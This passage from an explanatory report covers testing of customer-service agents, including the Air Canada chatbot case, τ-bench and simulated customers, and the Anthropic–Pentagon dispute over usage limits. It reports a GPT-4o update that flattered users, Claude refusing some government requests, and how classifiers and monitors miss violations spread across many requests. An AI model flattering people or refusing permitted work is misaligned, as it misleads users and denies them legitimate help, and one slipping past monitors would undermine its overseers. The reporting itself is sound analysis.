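The customer can reduce these conflicts by doing the grading and making the final decision itself. At Morgan Stanley, the bank's own advisers judged the answers, and its model-risk, legal and compliance teams helped turn the pilot's lessons into rules for later projects. OpenAI's staff could suggest improvements to the search, but according to published accounts they did not decide whether the result was good enough. A regional hospital without such teams would need the engineers more and be less able to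 check their work.

Another worry is that knowledge leaves with the engineers. OpenAI's original team hands its systems to the customer's own engineers or to a partner firm and moves on. AWS says it plans for this from the start. In its projects, the customer's engineers first observe, then build jointly, then run the system alone. Amazon says they keep documentation, operating instructions and a structured map of their company's data and terms. A good set of evals preserves knowledge too. Morgan Stanley's 500 questions would still be useful if everyone who wrote them had left, as long as somebody updated the answers when procedures changed.

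But the engineers can record only what happens while they are there. Nurses at Duke started reading patients' full records before phoning doctors, but only after Sepsis Watch had gone live. At Penda, the red alerts had little effect until managers coached the clinicians. Morgan Stanley's pilot lasted at least four months. An AWS team that left after a single 45-day cycle could miss changes like those at Duke and Penda, though a customer may be able to arrange further cycles.

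Customers may also become dependent on the developer. FIS expects to build later agents without Anthropic's engineers, but it plans to run them on Anthropic's models. AWS promises customers "self-sufficiency", but the systems run in their AWS accounts. In both cases the customer would still depend on the company that sent the engineers. Ownership of the evals also matters here, because a bank that has its own test questions and graders can run a rival's model on them and see what it would lose by switching. Morgan Stanley seems to be keeping the option to switch, since TechRadar's *Anthropic earmarks $100 million to train over 10,000 AI engineers* lists it among the organisations sending engineers to Anthropic's academy.

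It is uncertain how much of the work for one customer can be reused for the next. OpenAI hopes that about 20 per cent of what it builds for a first customer will be reusable, rising to 50 per cent after two or three more. Its best example of reuse began at Klarna, a payments company, where engineers needed a way to manage instructions for more than 400 customer-service policies. They wrote a common template, attached a set of evals to each type of request, and later used the same method in a much larger project at T-Mobile. OpenAI eventually turned the method into a product. Jarvis said that most of the team's other ideas were still at an early stage, and that its worst mistakes had come from generalising too soon.

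How much code can be reused is also a poor guide to how much of the safety work can be. Companies can share a template for a refund policy, but each needs its own limit above which a person must approve the refund. An engineer who has just finished a similar project might copy the old limit without asking. The same Epic sepsis model needed very different alert thresholds at Emory and Michigan.

Confidentiality restricts what the developer can learn. Morgan Stanley insisted that OpenAI retain none of its data, FIS keeps its clients' data on its own infrastructure, and classified defence work is open only to engineers with security clearance. The developer's researchers may therefore never see the conversation in which their model failed, but an engineer can still tell them the type of failure without the client's details. OpenAI says that its work with partners in finance, including Morgan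 Stanley and the investment bank Evercore, will inform its post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves.

Suppose an engineer placed at a bank notices that the model skips a step whenever a procedure spans two documents. The engineer can invent a harmless pair of documents that produces the same fault and send them to the researchers, who train the next version to handle them. But the invented documents may differ from the bank's in a way that matters, so the researchers cannot tell whether they have fixed the original fault until someone at the bank tests the new version on the real documents and reports the result.

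## Customer-service agents: turning a company's rules into tests

An embedded engineer discovers many of a customer's rules by watching people work. In customer service, most companies already have written rules on refunds, changes and complaints for their staff to consult. These rules should make an automated agent easier to specify, but they don't guarantee that the agent will follow them. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger the opposite of the policy on the airline's own website.

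### What the chatbot promised

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's policy page, but the policy excluded claims made after travel.

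Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38. Moffatt applied for the reduced fare on 17 November and later sent the airline a screenshot of the chat. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. It found that an airline owes its customers a duty of care, which normally means taking reasonable care that its statements are accurate. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for its whole website, including the chatbot. It also saw no reason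 why customers should check one part of the site against another. It awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

The decision mentions no outside developer. Even if another firm had built the chatbot, Moffatt had dealt only with the airline, so the airline, as deployer, would still have been responsible for the chatbot's statements. It could have tried to recover the money from its supplier, but it would probably have needed a contract with a specification that the chatbot had failed to meet.

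The case is a modest precedent. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls it an incremental development of law that had previously dealt with pre-programmed tools. Air Canada never told the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. The airline also relied on contract terms without supplying a copy, and a better-prepared defence might have done better.

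### From a policy to a test

The airline could have asked the chatbot whether a passenger who had already flown could still claim, and compared the answer with the policy page. But customers ask thousands of different questions, and newer agents can also take actions such as cancelling a booking or issuing a refund. Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, launched a test called τ-bench in June 2024 to measure how well agents handle such work from beginning to end.

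The agent receives a written policy and a set of tools, functions it can call to read or change a database of bookings or orders. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions about what the customer wants. When the conversation ends, a program determines whether the agent passes by comparing the database with the state that correct handling would have produced. The original version of the test has 165 tasks, 50 for an airline and 115 for a shop.

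In one airline task, the customer wants to change a basic economy ticket, which the policy does not allow. The agent should refuse, then offer to cancel the booking and make a new one. If it changes the ticket, the database will be wrong and the agent will fail. Grading takes little effort and is repeatable because nobody has to judge the wording.

An airline could turn its bereavement rule into tasks of this kind:

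| Simulated customer | Correct final database |
|---|---|
| Asks for the reduced fare before flying | Booking at the reduced fare |
| Flew home last week and wants a refund | No change |
| Has flown out on one ticket and flies home tomorrow on another | Depends on the meaning of "completed" |
| Flew home last week and has a screenshot of a chat promising a refund | Depends on whether the airline honours its mistakes |

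The third customer is in Moffatt's position. Moffatt flew out on 12 November, applied on the 17th and was due to fly home on the 18th. The policy, as the tribunal reports it, excluded requests made after travel "has been completed", which could mean travel on each ticket or the whole journey. Until the airline decides, a tester has no correct database to compare with. A supplier could guess, but the airline would have to pay if the guess were wrong.

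Checking only the database would also have passed Air Canada's chatbot, because its bad advice didn't change any booking. For some tasks, τ-bench also searches the agent's messages for required information. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out that τ-bench does not specify how it handles negation. A search for "within 90 days" would match both "you can claim within 90 days" and "you cannot claim within 90 days".

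### Scores, and errors in the answer keys

When Sierra launched τ-bench, agents built on GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, completed fewer than half of the tasks on average. A year later, *τ²-Bench* (2025) added a telecoms company whose customers have tools of their own, so the agent has to talk them through some steps. GPT-4.1 completed 74 per cent of the retail tasks, 56 per cent of the airline tasks and 34 per cent of the telecoms tasks. Part of the difficulty was communication. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points lower when it had to guide a customer than when it could take every step itself. For o4-mini, another OpenAI model, the gap was 25 points.

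The best models now solve nearly all of the telecoms tasks. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, which collects scores for many models, lists 99.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 98.9 per cent for GPT-5.4. Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench* marks the test as saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for it to tell them apart.

In March 2026, Sierra published harder tests in *τ³-Bench*, which describes a simulated bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents, as they might be in a real company. To handle a disputed payment, the agent may have to find the right policy, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. The best model tested, GPT-5.2, completed about 25 per cent of the tasks. It still completed only 40 per cent when given exactly the documents it needed, so finding the right rule was only part of the problem. Later models may well do better.

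Sierra also tested phone agents. Three commercial voice systems completed 31 to 51 per cent of tasks with clear audio, and 26 to 38 per cent with accents, background noise and interruptions. Text agents that reason before answering completed about 85 per cent. The voice agents most often had trouble identifying the caller, because an agent that mishears one letter of a name or email address cannot open the account. A company that validated its agent by text chat would need to test it again before using it on the phone.

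All these scores depend on the answer keys. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, part of a public leaderboard for agents, reports known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. Some keys contain wrong passenger details. Others require the agent to cancel a flight that the policy forbids it to cancel, so an agent that obeys the policy fails. Princeton HAL now also offers a cleaned set containing only the other 26 tasks. An agent that handled all 26 correctly and failed the 24 faulty ones would have scored 52 per cent on the original test.

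Faults can raise scores too. Some tasks have an empty answer key, which may reward guessing. If the right response is to refuse, an agent that does nothing leaves the database correct. Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* records that in December 2025 the leaderboard removed one agent's results because the agent's file of worked examples contained some of the test questions.

Sierra has corrected many tasks, often after outside audits (including one by Amazon) and suggestions from Anthropic. Specialists wrote the airline tasks, and nearly half still needed correction. A company that writes 50 tasks for its own agent should expect mistakes too, and it has no outside community to find them. It can at least ask experienced staff to handle the same cases, then investigate every disagreement between their decisions and the answer key.

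### Four customers with the same request

An agent may handle a request correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday, because a model's answers vary and customers phrase things differently. τ-bench measures this with pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts at the same task succeed. If a tester runs a task n times and the agent succeeds c times, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k),

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k trials in which every trial succeeded. The tester then averages it over all tasks.

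Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 trials of a task, so its estimated chance of success on one attempt is 75 per cent. To estimate the chance that four attempts all succeed, pass^4, the tester counts the C(8,4) = 70 ways to choose four trials and the C(6,4) = 15 ways to choose four successful ones, which gives 15/70, or about 21 per cent. Raising 75 per cent to the fourth power gives 32 per cent, but that method overestimates on average when the success rate is itself estimated from a few trials. Eight trials of one task are too few for a reliable estimate, so the measure is useful only when averaged over many tasks.

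A deployer cares about the 21 per cent because each attempt is a different customer. If four passengers ask for the same refund, the airline has to treat all four correctly. A programmer, by contrast, can often run an AI model four times and keep a version that works. By that standard the same agent would score 100 per cent, because it failed only twice and any four trials must include a success.

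Two agents with the same success rate can also differ greatly in how useful they are. Suppose one always handles 75 of 100 kinds of request correctly and never the other 25, while another handles every kind correctly 75 per cent of the time. Both score 75 per cent for one attempt, but their pass^4 scores are 75 and 32 per cent. The airline can send the 25 kinds of request that the first agent fails to its staff, but it can't safely leave any kind to the second agent. Clustered failures therefore help here, as long as the deployer finds the clusters before customers do, whereas they were a danger to the car maker whose detector missed a pedestrian in five frames running.

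When τ-bench launched in 2024, GPT-4o's pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25 per cent. Agents have become more accurate since, but a more accurate agent isn't always more consistent. In Princeton HAL's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, an agent that completed 32.1 per cent of tasks scored 0.69 for giving the same outcome on repeated runs, while one that completed 80.8 per cent scored 0.65. A deployer needs both figures, because an agent can be consistent by failing the same tasks every time.

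Some errors also matter much more than others. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared steps that change the database with steps that only read it or send a message. Each additional error in a database-changing step cut the odds of completing an airline task by up to 92 per cent. A cut of that size would lower a 75 per cent chance of success to 19 per cent. A deployer with little staff time for approvals should therefore use it to check refunds and cancellations before searches.

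### Rules the prompt leaves out

A company usually gives its rules to a rented model through the prompt, but cannot write everything down. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens to the requirements the company leaves out. D'Amour and colleagues had found that training data leave much of a model's behaviour undetermined, and a prompt also leaves much of it undetermined.

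The researchers collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They wrote prompts that each stated 10 of a task's requirements and checked the answers against all 20. In 41.1 per cent of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. On average, though, models met a requirement 22.6 per cent less often when the prompt left it out.

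Models inferred 70.7 per cent of the requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9 per cent of those that apply under certain conditions, such as warning about the weather. Much of a customer-service policy consists of conditional requirements. A model might well infer that a reply to a grieving passenger should be kind, but it cannot infer a particular airline's deadline for claims.

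The rate at which a model met a requirement it had to guess also varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another as the rate for a stated requirement. For example, if an airline adds a paragraph about lost luggage to its agent's prompt, the agent may stop mentioning a detail about refunds that was never in its instructions.

Stating every requirement in the prompt worked poorly. Models met a single stated requirement 98.7 per cent of the time, but when a prompt contained 19, GPT-4o met each of them 85.0 per cent of the time on average, so it broke nearly three per answer. Some requirements conflicted, but models also failed to meet many that did not. Yang and colleagues had more success with software that tries different combinations of requirements and omits those the model already meets unprompted. A company that does this still has to test for the omitted requirements, because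 it is relying on the model to keep meeting them without being told to.

The experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models probably follow long prompts better. Other language models did most of the grading, though they agreed with human graders 95.6 per cent of the time on a sample. The prompts were synthetic, so the percentages may not apply to a company's own prompt.

*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI coding agents ask the client about unclear requirements when building a complete customer-service agent. Each coding agent receives a company's records, existing code, a budget and access to a simulated client who knows what the company needs. The coding agents read the records superficially, asked the client almost nothing and delivered the first design that ran. Companies increasingly give this work to coding agents, so a deployer that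 uses one may need to provide upfront the rules that a human engineer would have asked about.

### When the developer changes the model

A developer can replace the model a deployer uses while the deployer's prompt stays the same. Yang and colleagues compared three versions each of GPT-4o and Llama 3. Most updates made little difference or improved results, but in 22.9 per cent of cases the newer version met a requirement less often. Compliance fell by more than 20 per cent for 5.9 per cent of the requirements the prompt didn't state, almost twice the share for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48 per cent less likely than the May version to produce skimmable text, and 14 per cent less likely to mention customer support.

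Customers can avoid model changes for a while by version pinning, which means requesting a dated version of the model instead of a general name that the developer may redirect to a newer one. A pinned version keeps the same weights, so earlier test results still apply. The customer misses later improvements, though, and the developer will eventually retire the version.

The notice period before a model's retirement then determines how much testing the deployer can do. It can start with a regression suite like Morgan Stanley's 500 questions. Suppose an airline has 200 test conversations, of which the old model passes 180 and the new one 176. A difference of four could easily be chance, but the new model might have failed 14 conversations that the old one passed, while passing 10 that the old one failed. The airline should run those 14 several more times, read the ones that keep failing, change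 the prompt and then repeat all 200. Two rounds of this and a short pilot could easily take 60 days. A deployer with a large safety case to update would need longer notice, which it has to negotiate before signing the contract.

Some teams keep the old model for as long as they can. One team interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) ran older models alongside new ones because updates could break its agents. Its prompts and tests depended on how a particular version behaved. Other teams avoided training models on their own data, partly because they would have to pay to retrain them after every upgrade.

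Developers' own tests do not always catch a harmful change. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and endorsed poor ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. It later explained that its standard tests and a trial with some users had given good results. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a specific test for flattery. A deployer's regression suite can likewise miss a problem that it has no test for.

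### How companies test the agents they run

Pan and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on practice. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had an agent in production or a pilot. About half of these agents served a company's own employees, and 40 per cent served outside customers.

Of the 31 survey respondents who answered the question about testing, 74 per cent had experts, operators or users check the agent's output, 52 per cent used another language model as a judge and 42 per cent used fixed rules such as a database check. All the interviewed teams that used a model as a judge combined it with human review. In some teams, an expert reviewed the answers the judge rated with low confidence, and staff also checked a random sample of those it rated with high confidence.

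Only 5 of the 20 interviewed teams had built a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with expected outcomes. The others relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare results from users given different versions of the agent. One supplier adapted its tools and dialogue so much for each client that a common benchmark was not feasible. A team in health insurance discovered some errors only after they had caused financial losses or delayed approval of patients' treatment.

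A/B tests are poor at catching errors that take time to surface. On the day of the chat, Moffatt received a clear answer and bought a ticket, which most companies would count as a success. The problem appeared only when the airline handled the refund claim.

Teams also limited the damage an agent could do. In the survey, 68 per cent of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and agents that served outside customers had especially restricted workflows. Some of these customer-facing agents had prompts of more than 10,000 tokens (word fragments), full of rules about what to avoid. The agents' owners have good reason to check whether the model still follows each rule, given Yang and colleagues' results with only 19 requirements.

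The survey drew heavily on the researchers' professional networks, and Pan and colleagues advise against treating its percentages as estimates for the whole industry. A newer survey, *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), has 80 respondents, but they build software-engineering agents, which are easier to check because a programmer can compile the code and run its tests. The respondents also rated how effective they thought various practices were, and a practice can be popular without catching many errors.

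### What simulated customers miss

A company can run thousands of conversations overnight if a language model plays the customer, but the results depend on how well the model plays the part. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in the 165 original τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, using the same agent and tasks for both.

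The simulated customers were too helpful. They tended to supply all the details at the start, whereas people gave them bit by bit, so the simulations rarely tested whether the agent would ask for a missing order number. They were also polite and rarely unsure of anything, and when the agent made a mistake, they tried another approach where a person would have objected. This made the agent's job easier, so it succeeded more often than it did with people.

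The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on a combined measure of how closely it resembled people, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating people. Simulators also rated the agent too generously afterwards, with GPT-5.1's overall ratings too high by 18 per cent of the scale.

The error from using simulated customers may be tolerable for a deployer that only wants an approximate success rate. Zhou and colleagues grouped tasks by difficulty and compared the agent's success rate with simulated customers to its rate with human ones. The average gap was about 10 percentage points when GPT-4o played the customer, not much more than the 8 points between different groups of people. With GPT-5.1, the gap was 17 points. All the people were paid to play customers, so the comparison cannot show how customers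 behave when their own money is at stake.

Testers also can't correct for the error by subtracting a fixed amount, because its size and direction vary. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran the retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated customers made the agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse than it was on hard ones. They were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A shop with many such customers could approve its agent based on simulated conversations and discover the problem only when customers complained.

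Better simulators may reduce the gap. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores the simulated customer separately from the agent, so a tester can discard a simulated customer that ignores its instructions, but it does not measure how human the customer seems. It cites studies in which models trained to imitate users seemed more human than ordinary assistants given the same role. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, however, four such specialised models scored only 47 to 67.

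Real conversations are the best check on all of this. A company can run its agent in shadow mode, where the agent drafts replies while staff answer the customer. The first draft shows how the agent handles a real opening message, which may be angry or lack an order number. After that, the customer is responding to what the employee wrote, so the agent's later drafts are for a conversation that might have gone differently if the agent had been answering. To find out how customers respond to the agent, the company has to let it talk to some of them, preferably starting with requests where staff can reverse a mistake.

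## Defence contracts: who sets the limits on use

An airline that buys an AI agent sets the refund rules the agent must follow. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, disagreed with Anthropic over whether the developer could set limits too. Anthropic was willing to sell its model, Claude, for nearly all military work, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement. The department wanted to use Claude for anything the law allows. The dispute led to two lawsuits, and the court papers show far more of the negotiation than the public usually sees of a defence contract.

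### How the negotiations failed

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account and sets out what the two sides do not dispute. Intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security users, on platforms run by Anthropic's partners. The partners had to accept a usage policy, the developer's rules on what customers may do with its models. This policy was looser than the commercial one and permitted foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always contained the two exceptions. The department seemed content with the policy, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

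That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most restrictions but kept the two exceptions. From December to March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged drafts with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. In January Pete Hegseth, the secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

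On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, barring it from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The court remarked that by using the Act the government would have treated the company as essential to national security, while by designating it the government treated it as a threat.

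Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade every military contractor to do any business with Anthropic, an order that government lawyers later conceded he had no authority to give. According to Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), OpenAI made its own deal with the department within hours. Michael kept negotiating with Anthropic, and on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

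### The developer's case

Amodei told the department that his proposals came from an understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing how it ran operations. In a public statement on 26 February, Anthropic said that current systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. It had offered to work with the department to make them more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

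Suppliers in other industries are also expected to disclose known weaknesses. Under the car industry's standards, a radar maker has to tell the car maker if its sensor detects vehicles late on bends. A firm that knew of such a weakness and kept quiet would deserve much of the blame for a crash. The radar maker only has to report the weakness and can leave the buyer to deal with it, whereas Anthropic also wanted to forbid the use. But Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, so the department could always have got what it wanted by buying elsewhere. Anthropic also said that operational decisions belonged to the military and that its exceptions concerned only "high-level usage areas".

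Anthropic argued mainly that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, a model might combine millions of scattered records, each of which an agency may lawfully hold, into a profile of every person in a city. Anthropic also raised one point about reliability, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

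### The department's case

The department replied that the law already sets limits and that a company should not add its own. Michael's memorandum recommending the designation said that terms stricter than the law gave Anthropic an "operational veto". The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief on the government's side, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that decisions about war must remain with officials accountable to the President and the public. If a government uses AI badly, voters can replace it, which they can't do with Anthropic's management.

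The institute adds that a vendor that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage. The department feared that Claude might refuse a lawful task during an operation and that people would die as a result. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that Claude had already turned down government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence.

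Michael also said that in a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. The California court took this as an offer to be flexible and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions. Both descriptions could be fair, because a company may offer such a call as a concession, while an officer with two minutes to act would still need the company's approval first.

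The department and Anthropic were arguing about future uses of the models and who would decide on them. Neither claimed that the exceptions had yet stopped a mission the department wanted to carry out. According to the German broadcaster DW, the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, the exceptions had not slowed the armed forces' use of its models.

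The recorded refusals also had little to do with the two exceptions. One agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The exceptions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, so deleting them would not have changed how likely Claude was to refuse a threat assessment.

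### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic had to sue twice because the department had acted under two laws. One, section 3252 of title 10, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security system. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that this definition refers to covert acts and does not cover a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She did not order the department to buy Claude, since nobody disputed that it could choose its suppliers.

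The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers "any person" who might manipulate a product so as to disrupt its function. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this act by two votes to one. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that Anthropic manipulates Claude "with noble intentions". He reasoned that manipulation was certain because the company deliberately trains Claude to refuse some uses, and that the act does not require a bad motive. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the act did require one.

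The judges also drew different conclusions from what was apparently the same incident. Steptoe says the appeals court relied on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms of use. In Lin's account, an unnamed Anthropic executive had talked to a software vendor and questioned a use of Claude. The record did not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the operation's legality or something else. Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

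Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The appeals court found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Because every developer of a language model trains it and can update it, this reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports a warning from seventeen former officials that no company could keep a promise to develop its products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation".

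The designation remains in force. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

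### What counts as mass surveillance

The phrase "mass surveillance of Americans" in a usage policy is too vague to test against, so it can't serve as a specification.

| Request | Mass surveillance? |
|---|---|
| Summarise one suspect's messages under a warrant | No |
| Summarise the messages of the suspect's 400 contacts | Unclear |
| Search two million Americans' purchases for a pattern typical of bomb-makers | Probably |
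| Search the same purchases, with names hidden until the model finds a match | Unclear |

Lawyers could reasonably disagree about the second and fourth rows. The term "lethal autonomous warfare" is also unclear in some cases. If a model picks the target and an officer has three seconds to cancel the attack, it is hard to say whether a human made the decision.

Anthropic and the department wanted different answers about what the words meant, so it mattered who would interpret them. An airline with an unclear refund rule, by contrast, can ask its managers what the rule means and write the answer into its tests. The department seems to have worried that it would plan operations around a phrase whose meaning Anthropic might later contest. The parties could have reduced this worry by agreeing on thirty or forty worked examples before signing. They exchanged contract language for three months,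 so they may have tried something similar.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI accepted the wording that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes the clause, which lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. But OpenAI also announced three red lines, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War* lists as mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. The first two closely resemble Anthropic's exceptions.

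OpenAI says it enforces these lines mainly by technical means. It runs the models in the cloud with a "safety stack" that includes classifiers, separate programs that check the model's use for signs of a violation. It does not supply models without safety training, or install any model on edge devices, meaning hardware in the field such as a drone. Briefly's *OpenAI shares its contract language and 'red lines'* quotes the company as saying it keeps "full discretion" over the safety stack and that OpenAI staff with security clearances are "in the loop".

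The surveillance clause in OpenAI's contract with the Department of War seems to add little to existing law. It bans "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", according to a commenter who quoted it in the forum discussion *Our Agreement with the Department of War*. The authorities are existing laws, orders and directives, so if they allowed some form of bulk monitoring, the clause would probably allow it too. OpenAI and the department later agreed on new surveillance wording, but readers still disagreed about how a court would interpret it.

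Each company criticised the other's method. OpenAI said that other laboratories had relied primarily on usage policies, which fairly describes how Anthropic's two exceptions worked. Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal message, for which he apologised after it leaked.

The department's choice is hard to explain by technical risk alone. Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a military operation, but Anthropic had no access to deployed models. OpenAI runs its own safety stack and can update the classifiers, so it has more practical power to interrupt the department's work than Anthropic had. If training a model to refuse counts as manipulation, running a classifier that blocks requests presumably does too. The department may have trusted OpenAI more, or cared most that OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes"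 in writing.

### Six ways to make a limit hold

The two agreements rely on different combinations of six methods.

| Method | Who can check that the limit holds | Who can change it | What classification hides from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract wording | The department, or a court if somebody sues | Both parties together | Whether the department has kept to it |
| Usage policy | The same, since it works through a contract | The developer drafts it and the customer must accept it | The uses it is supposed to govern |
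| Trained refusals | Either party, with test prompts | The developer, by training a new model | Which real requests the model refuses |
| Safeguards run by the developer | The developer, as far as its access goes | The developer | Flagged requests, unless its staff have clearance |
| Cloud-only hosting | Both parties | The developer, by handing over a copy of the model | What the department does with the output |
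| Cleared engineers on site | The engineers, for the projects they can see | The department, by withdrawing access | Everything, for colleagues without clearance |

Written limits on use are weak mainly because the developer can't see a breach. Anthropic could not view the department's prompts. Claude Gov contained a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the monitor could not block anything. If an analyst had broken the policy, Anthropic would have relied on someone inside the department to report it. Written limits still have some use, because officials and contractors generally follow the rules they have signed, and an inspector or a court can enforce them later.

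Trained refusals work without anyone monitoring use, but they can block legitimate requests. The model has only the text it is given, so it can't verify that the person asking about a nerve agent works for a health agency, or that a list of names came from a foreign intercept.

A safeguard such as a classifier has to balance missed violations against false alarms. Suppose the department sends 100,000 requests a day, 10 of which cross a red line. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of other requests would catch nine violations and flag about 100 legitimate requests. If it only reports the flagged requests, cleared staff must read about 109 a day to find the nine violations. If it blocks them, it also stops about 100 legitimate requests a day, possibly including an urgent one, which is what the department said it feared. Surveillance is even harder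 to detect, because it may consist of 10,000 requests, each about one person and none suspicious on its own.

Keeping a model in the cloud rules out a drone that carries the model on board and keeps attacking after it loses its radio link. A drone could still send pictures to the cloud and receive a target back, and OpenAI would need its classifiers or cleared staff to detect that use.

Engineers with security clearance can learn from watching the work, as engineers placed with commercial customers do, but the department controls their access. They can report a failure to the developer's researchers only if the report reveals no classified information.

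### What the department tests

The department runs its own tests on new versions of Claude, according to a court declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, who heads Anthropic's public-sector business. The government did not rebut his account and relied on part of it. Before anyone may use a new version operationally, the department and the cloud companies that host it run security tests and independent evaluations. The evaluators send prompts that imitate real tasks and compare the responses with answers from baseline models and people. Anthropic does not perform or supervise this work and only responds to feedback and requests.

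Other approvals concerned security. A counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in June 2025 Claude received authorisation for demanding levels of government cloud security. These approvals show that the company can protect secrets and that the service is hard to break into, but they give little indication of whether Claude will misread an intercepted message.

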